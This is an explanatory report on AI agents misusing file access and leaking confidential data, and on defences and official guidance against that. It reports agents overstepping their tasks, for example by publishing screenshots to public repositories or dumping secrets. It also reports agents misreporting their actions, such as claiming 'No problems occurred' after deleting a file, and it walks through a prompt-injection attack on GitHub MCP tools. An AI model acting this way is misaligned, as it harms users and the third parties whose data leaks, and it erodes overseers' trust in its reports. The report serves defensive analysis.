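The best overview is *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without approvals. The paper collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. The paper leaves out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

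| Type of report | Number | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 158 | Confirmed harm |
| Exploit | 49 | A demonstrated way to attack |
| Weakness | 83 | A flaw, with no demonstrated harm |

They measured impact in the 207 incidents and exploits and looked for causes in all 290 reports. They labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an AI agent label the whole set and reviewed its labels.

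Most of the harm was damage. Agents wrongly overwrote or changed files in 44% of the 207 reports and deleted them in 39%. They leaked secrets in 17%. These two kinds of harm are quite different for someone with a confidentiality duty:

| | Damage | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports | 83% | 17% |
| Examples | An agent wipes a drive or replaces working code with stubs | An agent reveals a password file or a login key |
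| How the user finds out | Something is missing or broken | Often only if someone tells her |
| Remedy | Restore a backup, if she has one | Change the password; she cannot call back a client's letter |

In reports that showed whether the user noticed the problem, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed. The unnoticed cases typically involved the theft of login details. In 40% of the reports with a known outcome, the user permanently lost some or all of what the agent had damaged.

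The 17% probably understates how often agents expose confidential text. Zhong and colleagues describe leaks of keys, password files and login credentials. An agent that opened three confidential files while sorting invoices probably wouldn't appear in the survey, because nothing broke and its user had no fault to report. The closest example is an agent that was supposed to find a file in one project but searched the user's entire home directory.

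### Causes in the model, the software and the user's approvals

Zhong and colleagues assigned causes to the model, the program that runs it (the "harness"), and the user who approves its actions. Many reports had more than one cause, so the counts for each cause add up to more than 290.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
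| Program | 218 | Protections that failed (147), permissions that didn't suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), approval requests that were hard to understand (31) |

Prompt injection was a cause in only 7% of the reports. It probably accounts for a larger share of the leaks than of the damage, since attackers usually want secrets. But even if all 21 injection reports were leaks, a dozen or so of the roughly 35 leaks (17% of 207) must have had another cause.

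More often, the model pursued the right task but did more than the user wanted, which happened in 50 reports. In 38, it ignored an instruction that was still in its context window. In 28, the program dropped the instruction when it shortened a long session, a problem that a better model alone could not fix.

The causes also contribute to one another. One user of the code editor Cursor switched off its delete protection only so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

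These figures don't measure how often agents fail. Millions of people use coding agents, and these 290 reports come from people who chose to publish them. A wiped drive is more likely to prompt a post than a file read by mistake, and security researchers go looking for flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but products attract more reports when they are popular or when their users already discuss faults on GitHub. Professionals with confidentiality duties are probably almost absent from the sample. A lawyer whose agent read the wrong client's file has little reason to describe it in public, and doing so might breach her duty again.

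The survey is therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail. It also ends in March 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

### The missing configuration file

An agent can leak secrets during a harmless task without anyone intending it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the PC instead and exposed live passwords.

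Environment variables are named settings that the operating system makes available to programs. Developers often put passwords there to keep them out of the code. With the usual workings of a coding agent filled in, the steps were probably these:

1. The user asks for a code review.
2. The assistant looks for a configuration file and finds nothing.
3. The missing settings might be in the environment variables, so the assistant prints them. The simplest command prints every variable, whether or not the task needs it.
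4. The output includes passwords for live systems and access tokens for HR systems.
5. The program adds the output to the prompt, sends it to the model's provider, and saves it in the transcript.

A programmer might do the same when a configuration file is missing, but only she would see the output. The assistant could have requested one variable by name or told the user the file was missing. Either would have been enough for a code review.

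Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files. Udinmwen attributes the repetition to agents' lack of institutional memory and their disregard of past warnings. A user's correction lasts only for the session in which she makes it, unless she or the agent saves it somewhere that later sessions load, though she may reasonably think that correcting the agent once has solved the problem.

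The assistant also admitted the leak, which gave the article its title. Such an admission is a reason to check the transcript, but it is generated text like any other answer and may be wrong. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, 68% of agents continued as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account. One reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

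A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, described a similar case on Google's developer forum in *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*. The user reported that the agent read a local file of secrets and printed the tokens that control the user's Telegram bots. It then used the tokens to make real requests to Telegram and tried to send messages to several chats. This is one person's account, but it shows why an unnecessary read can matter even if the provider is completely trustworthy, since the agent can use a password once it is in the context window.

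### Copies the software makes

The program around a model can leak secrets even when the model does nothing unusual. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports research by the security firm Apiiro. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the program saves that approval in a settings file. Any password in the command can be saved too, and a developer who later publishes the project may publish the settings file with it. Apiiro found at least 1,122 secrets in these settings files in public code repositories, and another 1,160 in places such as shared settings, old versions of files and saved agent transcripts.

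These users chose "don't ask again" to stop an approval prompt from reappearing, and nothing in that wording suggests that the program will write down a password.

xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded whole repositories to cloud storage without the user's consent, according to *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), an OECD entry in a database of AI incidents. The uploads included every past version of the code and any passwords in it, even when the user had told the tool not to access certain files. xAI disabled the feature. The model did not initiate the uploads, so a user could have supervised every action it took and still had their files exposed.

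### Cyberhaven's publishing test

Those leaks were by-products of other work, but the data security firm Cyberhaven tested agents whose task was to publish. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes the test. Agents in a simulated company had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could read internal documents with the relevant figures, including board papers and customer data marked as confidential. Cyberhaven counted a disclosure when information from the confidential material became publicly accessible, whether the agent published a whole file or put a few figures in the report.

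The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 runs. 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, names the models as DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and GPT-6.1, and says the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality. The three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, disclosed something in 57 of 60 runs and published entire confidential files in 16. The remaining 30 disclosures came from 40 runs of Claude and GPT-6.1, a lower rate of three in four.

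The agents could ask a simulated user for permission, but the researchers had programmed that user to tell them to use their own judgment. Few real managers would answer a question about board papers that way, so the setup may have made some leaks more likely. However, in 54 of the 87 disclosures, the agent published before the user had replied, so a stricter reply would have come too late. In 69, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user.

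Even a user who reads every request carefully can, in good faith, approve publishing the performance report if the agent doesn't mention the board papers.

Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in the result because it launched a security product for AI agents on 5 November, less than three weeks before the Taiwanese report (Cyberhaven, 2026). Business Quarter notes that the product was not part of the experiment, so the test doesn't show that it would have prevented any leaks. Most of the classification was automated, but people reviewed 29 runs and confirmed that confidential information had become public in every one. A more serious limit is that the firm tested only one simulated company and one task, which required agents to publish material from a collection that included secrets. The 87% therefore can't serve as an estimate for agents that sort invoices or correct code.

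Researchers with no commercial interest have found the same kind of failure. Singapore AISI (2026) and its South Korean counterpart tested three agents on realistic tasks with no attacker involved. None of the agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. They often finished the task but opened information they didn't need or gave it to the wrong people.

Models also differ greatly in how much they leak. UKP Lab, a language technology research group in Darmstadt, measured how much agents overshare when they fill in forms and send messages for a user. Among agents that completed more than 75% of their tasks, leakage ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are older models, but the gap suggests that a firm can't infer how much an agent will leak from how well it completes tasks.

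### PixelLeak

In September 2026, *PixelLeak*, a report by the computer security vendor Glow, identified more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub through their agents. The organisations include a leading AI company and several of the largest US corporations.

When a developer changes how a program looks, her colleagues want to see screenshots from before and after. A person can attach these to a GitHub review page through a web browser, but agents work through text commands, which had no way to attach images. So many agents put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them from the private review.

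Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and a version of the game Minesweeper. The developer wanted reviewers to see the screenshots, and wanted nothing in the private repository except the program's one file. The agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub would not display images from a private repository on the review page. It concluded that hosting them elsewhere was the only way to meet both requirements, and created a public repository. The agent followed both instructions but made unreleased work public, which the developer hadn't thought to forbid.

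Some of the images contained sensitive information. A financial services firm's screenshots included a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent published an internal billing screen. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) also lists a utility company's billing records among the exposed material. The utility company had no part in choosing the agent and no way to know about it.

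The employers had little chance of noticing. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the accounts the company's security staff monitor. Scanners for leaked secrets were also little help, because they read text rather than images.

At one software company, the workaround spread to more than a dozen agents within about a week. They saved it as a skill to use on every development task and published over a thousand screenshots and recordings. The agents wrote the harmful instruction themselves because the workaround had worked, but it persisted just as it would have if an attacker had planted it in a skill file.

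Glow counted images that anyone could download, which may be more than strangers actually saw. The company also benefits from publicity about such leaks. Still, the images are real and came from actual employers, so PixelLeak is stronger evidence that agents expose information during routine work than a simulation would be.

### Agents of Chaos

An agent can also leak information because someone asks it a question. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with lasting memory, an email account and access to Discord chat. It could run any command and change any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

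A researcher who did not own the agent told it that he urgently needed some emails and asked for a list of everything that had arrived since the previous day. The agent sent him 124 email records, including senders and subject lines, and most had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text as well, it sent nine emails that were unrelated to him.

In another case, the researchers filled a fictional owner's mailbox with ordinary correspondence that contained his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a stranger asked for the whole email instead, it sent everything unredacted, including the number.

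The agents did refuse some requests. One would not arrange a meeting with its owner for someone it didn't know, but it gave away the owner's private email address while refusing. Shapira and colleagues found that agents mainly refused requests that looked harmful, whereas a request for "all emails since yesterday" looks like office work.

The testers were trying to cause trouble, and some lied about who they were or why they were in a hurry, but they didn't need a hidden instruction or any technical skill. Receptionists face the same trick on the telephone, and a good one asks why the caller wants to know. The study was designed to show that these failures can happen, and it explicitly doesn't estimate how often agents would be deceived this way. The set-up was unusually permissive, since few firms would give one agent a full mailbox, unlimited commands and a public chat account.

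If a law firm let an agent read client email so that it could answer enquiries helpfully, anyone who wrote to the firm could ask the agent about that email. The mailbox's access controls wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to read it. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that an ordinary question could cause the leak without an attack.

### Neither the user's decision nor an attacker's theft

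In PixelLeak, the developer asked for screenshots that her colleagues could see, and a customer's billing records became public without any outsider interfering. Rules written for prompting mostly address leaks in which the user decides to paste, upload or submit a text, and security measures mostly address leaks caused by an attacker, so neither fits this case.

A defender of the older rules could reasonably argue that a user who connects her files to an agent has decided to let the provider receive them. The Kansas judge in Tillman's case reasoned in much the same way. The argument is weaker for publication, even if she also gave the agent an account that could publish and turned off the approval prompts. A manager who lets an agent read board papers has accepted that the provider will receive them, but not that the public will. And users in the survey who switched on automatic approval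 did so to avoid hundreds of interruptions, not to release a particular file.

Defences designed against theft can miss these leaks. Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to combine private data with a way to send it out, as long as the agent reads nothing from strangers. Cyberhaven's agents, as described, met that condition because they worked from the company's own documents, yet they disclosed secrets in most runs. A firm that follows the rule could therefore wrongly believe that its confidential files are safe.

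These leaks are closer to accidents, such as sending a letter to the wrong address. A general duty of confidentiality covers accidents too, so the gap is in the narrower rules and the checks based on them. After PixelLeak, a developer and her employer's security team could truthfully report that she had uploaded nothing and nobody had broken in. An employer that investigates only reported uploads or intrusions would then have no reason to look.

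Treating leaks as accidents also changes which precautions make sense. Business Quarter distinguishes permission to read confidential records from permission to distribute them. An agent that needs board papers for an internal analysis does not need an account that can publish on the web. When the task is to publish a report, the person who approves it should check the finished report herself, because in most of the Cyberhaven disclosures the agent had never mentioned the material that leaked.

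## Telling an agent not to read a file, and preventing it

A firm that wants to keep board papers away from an agent can tell the agent not to open them. Software projects already give agents many such instructions. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular GitHub projects and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26% of them. About 78% of these projects' instructions prohibited something.

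### Written rules and built-in controls

The model reads CLAUDE.md and decides how to act on it. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as permission rules, which the program applies whatever the model decides. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) measured how many written security rules built-in controls could enforce.

Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 and extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "never", "must" or "ask before". A language model classed 870 of these extracts as security rules. Yan then used it to judge whether a documented Claude Code control could enforce each rule without extra programming. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 extracts without seeing the model's answers.

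| Who judged, and how strictly | Security rules with a matching control |
|---|---|
| The language model, on all 870 rules | 16.6% |
| One practitioner, by a loose standard | 14.3% |
| Both practitioners, by a strict standard | 4.4% |

Under the strict standard, a control matched a rule only if it covered all of it, including any conditions and who must give approval. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because Claude Code can refuse that exact command, but "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none because no built-in control can check whether a file contains a secret. Strong wording such as "never" did not reliably make a rule more likely to have a matching control.

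Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel", because a developer who writes a rule there gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it. A firm that pastes its AI policy into such a file has the same problem. The policy looks complete, and the firm may find out only after a leak that nothing enforces it.

The figures cover controls that exist, whether or not people have switched them on, so built-in controls could enforce an even smaller share of the rules. But some teams write their own checks, which Yan did not count. A separate review of 50 whole files found that the keyword search had caught only about two thirds of their security rules.

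The two examples suggest that a confidentiality policy for agents should name locations wherever possible. A firm can enforce "do not open the folder for client B" because software can recognise a folder, but it can't directly enforce "do not open anything confidential" because someone or something has to judge each file first.

Written instructions are still worth having. Yan cites earlier research in which removing one sentence about the limits of a task raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. But instructions only make such actions less likely, which is not enough for a professional who owes a duty of confidentiality.

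### Five layers of protection

The ways to keep an agent out of a file run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Layer | What enforces it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A request in a prompt or instruction file | Nothing, since the model interprets it | The model may misread it, lose it or follow someone else's instruction |
| An ignore list | The agent's own file tools | Other tools may not check the list |
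| A permission rule | The agent program | The rule may not match every form of access |
| A sandbox | The operating system or a virtual machine | The agent can still use anything inside |
| A separate account or machine | The operating system or physical separation | Someone has to move the right files there |

An ignore list names files that an agent should leave alone. Docker's *Ignoring files* describes one for the company's own agent. The agent's file tools omit the listed files from directory listings and searches, and block attempts to open or change them. But the list does not restrict commands that the agent runs. Docker warns that it "is not a sandbox" and recommends adding permission rules or a sandbox where a user needs a real boundary.

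Ignore lists that look alike can also differ in how much access they block. Many projects have a .gitignore file, which lists files to leave out of version control. Docker's agent hides those files from listings but will still open them, so a user who relies on .gitignore for confidentiality has much less protection than she may think.

Permission rules are stronger than instructions because Claude Code enforces them, not the model, according to Anthropic's documentation. The University of Vermont recommends them for any location that Claude should never touch, and notes that users cannot override a rule their institution has set centrally. Rules that block particular commands are less dependable. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the usual form of a command and "isn't a security boundary" around the program.

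A sandbox works however the agent words a command, but users need to know what it covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the agent runs, while the agent's file tools follow the permission rules. A professional who sets up only the sandbox or only the rules may leave the same file open through the other route. She can avoid this gap by running the whole agent program in a container (an isolated environment on the same computer) or a virtual machine. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the options it compares.

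None of this isolation changes what the agent sends to the model's provider, so the three confidential files are safe only if she leaves them out of the virtual machine or keeps them under an account the agent cannot use.

### Files that a compiler may read and an agent may not

Keeping files elsewhere is harder when another program needs them for the agent's task. Shobhan Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code to work on a program that simulates fluid flow. The agent edits the code, builds the program and uses the error messages to correct its edits. Part of the code contains a research group's unpublished models, and groups license some such models on terms that forbid passing them on. The compiler has to open those files to build the program, but the agent must not read them, because whatever it reads is sent off the computer.

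*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) examines why it is hard to let a compiler read a file while preventing the agent from reading it. The agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account. The permission rules match commands and locations, and the sandbox matches locations, but neither can restrict access based on which program will use the text. The instruction file can contain the full rule but cannot enforce it.

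Roy listed 15 ways protected text could reach the agent and checked which protections covered each. The container covered none, because the protected files were inside it.

| Protection that covered the route | Routes |
|---|---|
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Sandbox and permission rules | 2 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The table covers one set-up and doesn't measure how often protection fails. Roy had seen the software refuse two of the routes and worked out the rest from documentation and reasoning. No second person checked the classification. Even so, the table supports Vermont's point that a user can't rely on permission rules or a sandbox alone.

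The arrangement also took work to maintain. Over five weeks, Roy's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586, although it protected only two locations. The last revision fixed an inconsistency in which 15 commands were blocked for one location but not the other, and added no new command names. A list that long is hard to check by reading, so Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory of protected files.

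In seven weeks of ordinary work, Claude Code refused 64 commands. In 54 cases, the agent had chained several commands together, and the program rejected the whole chain because of one part. At least four refusals concerned the protected files, but none blocked ordinary work on them. Most of the inconvenience came from other limits, such as those on deleting files or reaching other directories.

Roy also considers keeping the protected files under a second account. The agent would submit its code to a program run by that account, and the program would build the code and return a filtered reply. An ordinary user can set this up, but it is hard to decide how much the filter should let through, because a full error message may quote a line of the protected code and a bare "failed" leaves the agent unable to correct its mistake. A person also has to maintain the build instructions, since an agent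 that could edit them might expose the files. Roy considers the arrangement suitable when the protected files rarely change and are separate from the code the agent edits, but not when the protected files are still being developed. In Roy's own set-up, the agent can see the error messages, and Roy accepts some exposure.

The researcher with the hospital records moves the data where the agent can't access it and runs the script herself, which serves the same purpose as Roy's second account. She also has to read any error message before pasting it to the agent, in case it includes text from a patient's record.

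### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues, who compiled the survey of 290 reports, built a filesystem called YoloFS that applies limits to files rather than to commands. It has three parts:

- **Staging.** The agent works on what looks like the real folder, but YoloFS holds its changes separately. The user reviews them at the end and decides whether to keep them.
- **Snapshots.** YoloFS saves the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what changed. The agent can return to an earlier state if a command did something unexpected.
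- **Progressive permission.** If the agent or a program it started tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses and asks the user. She can allow or refuse the access once, or make her answer a rule for that location.

Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component. An ordinary approval prompt would show a routine build command. YoloFS lets the build start, then prompts the user for permission when the build tries to read her private login key. She is much more likely to understand that prompt, and her answer applies no matter which command tries to read the key.

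The researchers tested Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For instance, a formatting tool also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, such as when a deployment script deleted the source folder. YoloFS still held those changes back, so the user could reject them.

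The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to notice. An agent might overlook the same damage in a project with thousands of files, and so might a user reviewing a long list of changes.

They also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or searching a file, to see how often each product interrupted its user:

| Product | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
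|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing its success rate. Codex did equally well by running commands in a sandbox and asking for approval only when a command had to run outside it. Each task was a single operation, and an automated user approved every request, so the test doesn't show how people would answer or how either approach would perform over a day's work.

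YoloFS protects files better against damage than against exposure, because it can undo a deletion but not a read. In the tests, it let the agent open anything in the project folder without asking. With those settings, an agent sorting the 200 files could still freely read the three confidential ones unless its owner had blocked them by name. YoloFS records the requests it refused or asked the user about, but not reads that a rule already allowed, so she could not use that record to list the 60 files.

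It also wouldn't solve Roy's problem. A YoloFS rule applies to a location no matter which program accesses it, so a rule that blocked the agent would also block the compiler.

### Controlling where information goes

An agent often needs to read a confidential file to do its work. Information-flow control lets the agent read the file but restricts where the information may go afterwards. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes a version called SAMOS for tools that agents reach through MCP.

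SAMOS puts a gateway between the agent and these tools. A developer or administrator labels each tool "high" or "low" by how confidential its sources and destinations are. The gateway also keeps a label for the session and updates it as the agent uses tools. Before each tool use, it checks the labels against the organisation's policy.

Ntousakis applies the design to a known attack on GitHub's MCP tools:

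1. A user asks her agent to deal with the reported problems in her public project.
2. The agent reads the reports, which anyone can write. The gateway labels the session "low".
3. One report contains an attacker's instruction to collect information from the user's private projects and publish it.
4. The agent follows the instruction and tries to open a private project.
5. The gateway refuses, because its policy does not let a session that has taken in public text read private files.

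The attack fails even if the model obeys the attacker completely, because the gateway prevents any session from combining untrusted content with private data, two parts of the lethal trifecta.

A policy can also stop a session that has read confidential material from writing to a public place. That would help prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In a test like Cyberhaven's, where the agent's job was to publish a report, an agent that had opened the board papers could no longer publish even the harmless parts. Someone would have to prepare a public set of figures first, or check the report and publish it themselves.

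The labels are coarse. A law firm would mark the files of client A and client B both as "high", so SAMOS would not stop the agent from quoting B's prices in a summary for A. A tool that can open both public and private projects also needs changes before the gateway can detect which kind the tool is about to read. Two related systems, CaMeL and FIDES, allow finer distinctions by tracking pieces of data instead of whole tools, but Ntousakis argues that labelling data in such detail is hard at scale.

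SAMOS also relies on people to label the tools correctly and on the tools to behave as described. It does not control file access that bypasses the gateway, and it lets confidential text enter the context window, so the provider still receives it. The design is promising but largely untested, since the thesis works through one attack and gives no success rates.

Users of ordinary products may have to wait for protections like these. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the research proposals and the commercial products.

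### Approval fatigue

For now, many products rely on asking the user for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve them without much scrutiny. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands.

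People also become less careful as approval prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid developers, about 17% refused the dangerous command when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The developers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to care. A policy like Arizona's, which requires a person to approve each action, could easily produce more than 50 prompts in an afternoon.

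*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A vendor therefore shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user wants future requests approved automatically, and a client shouldn't treat them as evidence that her lawyer considered each file.

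*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so they may be replacing one kind of supervision with another. Interrupting is a sensible way to stop an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but it works less well for confidentiality, because by the time a user sees the wrong file name on her screen, the agent may already have sent the text.

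Better permission prompts can reduce the harm when users click "Always Allow" without reading. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that limited each of these approvals to a particular boundary, such as one folder, while the ordinary version gave permission for the whole tool.

Anthropic addresses this by having a classifier review actions in auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the design, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The company wrote that the classifier should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. A more basic problem for confidentiality is that, in that design, the classifier does not review the agent's use of its file-reading tool, which also needs no approval in manual mode.

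### Whether tight limits make an agent useless

People who object to tight limits have a good case, because an agent saves time by finding what it needs without asking, and a limit protects nothing once users switch it off. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring. In the survey by Zhong and colleagues, a sandbox that did not suit the task contributed to 41 of the 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to switch it off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

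But limiting what an agent can read hinders its work less than limiting what it can do. Roy's refusals came mostly from rules about deleting files and reaching other directories. An agent that can work freely in a small folder needs fewer of those rules because it can do less harm. It doesn't need a manuscript under review to sort invoices, so its owner can keep the manuscript elsewhere without making the agent less useful.

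The objection is strongest when the task requires the protected text. An agent can't correct a compiler error it isn't allowed to see, or summarise a contract it isn't allowed to open. The owner then has to choose between using a provider that her duty allows, running a model on her own hardware, and doing that part of the work herself. Invented data can sometimes replace the real data, as with the hospital records, but an invented contract wouldn't help a lawyer who needs a summary of the real one.

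In the folder of 200 files, most of the work is finding the three confidential ones. Their owner could instead move the invoices she recognises into a new folder and give the agent access only to that folder. If she misses an invoice, it stays unsorted and she can fix that later, but if she searches for the confidential files and misses one, the agent may send it to the provider.

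## What official guidance on agents covers and what it would need to add

The owner of the 200 files can tell from how agents behave that she should move her invoices to a separate folder. The guidance that governments published in 2026 would lead her to much the same precaution, but it would help her far less once a confidential file had gone to the wrong recipient.

### The main texts and their legal force

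In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents and called it the first of its kind (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, covers similar topics with a focus on security. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it in May. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published a report on agents. CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to cyber attacks, has issued a warning about agents, listed in its *Advisories*.

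| Text | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | 22 January 2026; version 1.5 on 20 May, updated 5 June | Voluntary |
| The six agencies' guide | 1 May 2026 | Advisory |
| The ICO's report | January 2026 | None |
| CERT-In's advisory | 15 October 2026 | Advisory, but influential |

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In India, CERT-In's advisories lack the statutory force of its 2022 Directions, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), which was writing about an earlier advisory. But regulators increasingly treat high-severity advisories as benchmarks for compliance, and CERT-In rated the October advisory "critical".

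The ICO's report has the least force because, according to Inside Privacy, it states that it is not meant as guidance. In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agentic AI and a code of practice on AI during 2026/27.

The six agencies also refer readers to two documents from NIST, the US standards body. These are its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and its 2020 guide to zero trust architecture, a way of designing networks so that no user or program is trusted automatically. Both documents predate products like Claude Code. They support the general principle of narrow access but don't explain how a firm should apply it to an agent that chooses its own files.

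### Singapore's framework

IMDA asks organisations to look at an agent's *action-space* and *autonomy* separately. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. This is an improvement on California's bar guidance, which puts access and autonomy on a single scale.

IMDA illustrates the distinction with four versions of a programming agent. One can list the files in a folder but needs approval to read any of them. Another can search and read every file without approval, but cannot change files or reach outside systems. IMDA places both on the "smaller action-space" side of its chart, but the difference between them matters greatly for a duty of confidentiality. Given the folder of 200 files, the first agent sends the provider the file names and the contents of any files its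 owner approves, while the second may send the names and contents of all 200.

The framework makes up for some of this elsewhere. It lists access to sensitive data as a risk factor of its own, and adds that the risk grows if the agent has a lasting memory that can carry the data into later sessions. It also gives organisations these recommendations about access:

- Give an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and enforce the limit with access controls instead of a prompt.
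- Give each agent its own identity, linked to a person or department who answers for it.
- Let permissions expire with the session or after a set time, and never let them exceed those of the person who granted them.
- Ask vendors how they store and use data, and whether they log tool calls and access history. If they can't answer, keep sensitive data away from the product or choose another.

The ceiling in the third recommendation would not protect the three confidential files, because their owner is allowed to open all 200. Only the first recommendation, least privilege, would keep the agent out of them. According to Mondaq's summary, the framework's technical controls also include limits on writing to databases and a list of trusted servers.

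IMDA wants a person to approve irreversible actions, such as sending communications or permanently deleting data. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. This could catch an agent that opens the wrong client's files, if the software has a record of which client the agent is working for.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a test of reversibility can mislead. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. About 60% of requests fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards.

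That tier includes requests for access, which Dayos considers fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw someone's access to a folder, but anyone who opened the files in the meantime has still read them. A law firm that copied this method would also need to ask, for each task, whether anyone could take back what the agent had read or passed on.

### The six cyber agencies' guide

The cyber agencies are stricter. They tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data.

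The first instruction has a gap. Sorting invoices is a low-risk task, but the danger in the example comes from the other files in the folder, so someone who assessed only the task would miss it. The agencies' own example of excessive permission fits this danger better. They describe a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person who asked.

They recommend limiting an agent to the exact resources, operations and period a job requires, with credentials that expire when it is done. They cover logging in more detail than IMDA does. Organisations should record which tools an agent used and "what information it retrieved", which would cover the 60 files the agent opened while looking for invoices. The agent should have no write access to its logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them.

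The agencies admit that such logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes them hard to use. But a log kept to meet a confidentiality duty needn't contain the agent's reasoning or the text of each file. File names, times and recipients would usually be enough to work out whom to notify, and recording only these would avoid creating another copy of the confidential material.

The agencies also say a human should give approval before "network egress", meaning data leaving the organisation's network. As with California's ban on "autonomous external transmission", it is unclear whether this covers an agent's requests to its own model's provider. The agencies could remove the doubt by telling firms to list approved recipients and require human approval before data goes to anyone else.

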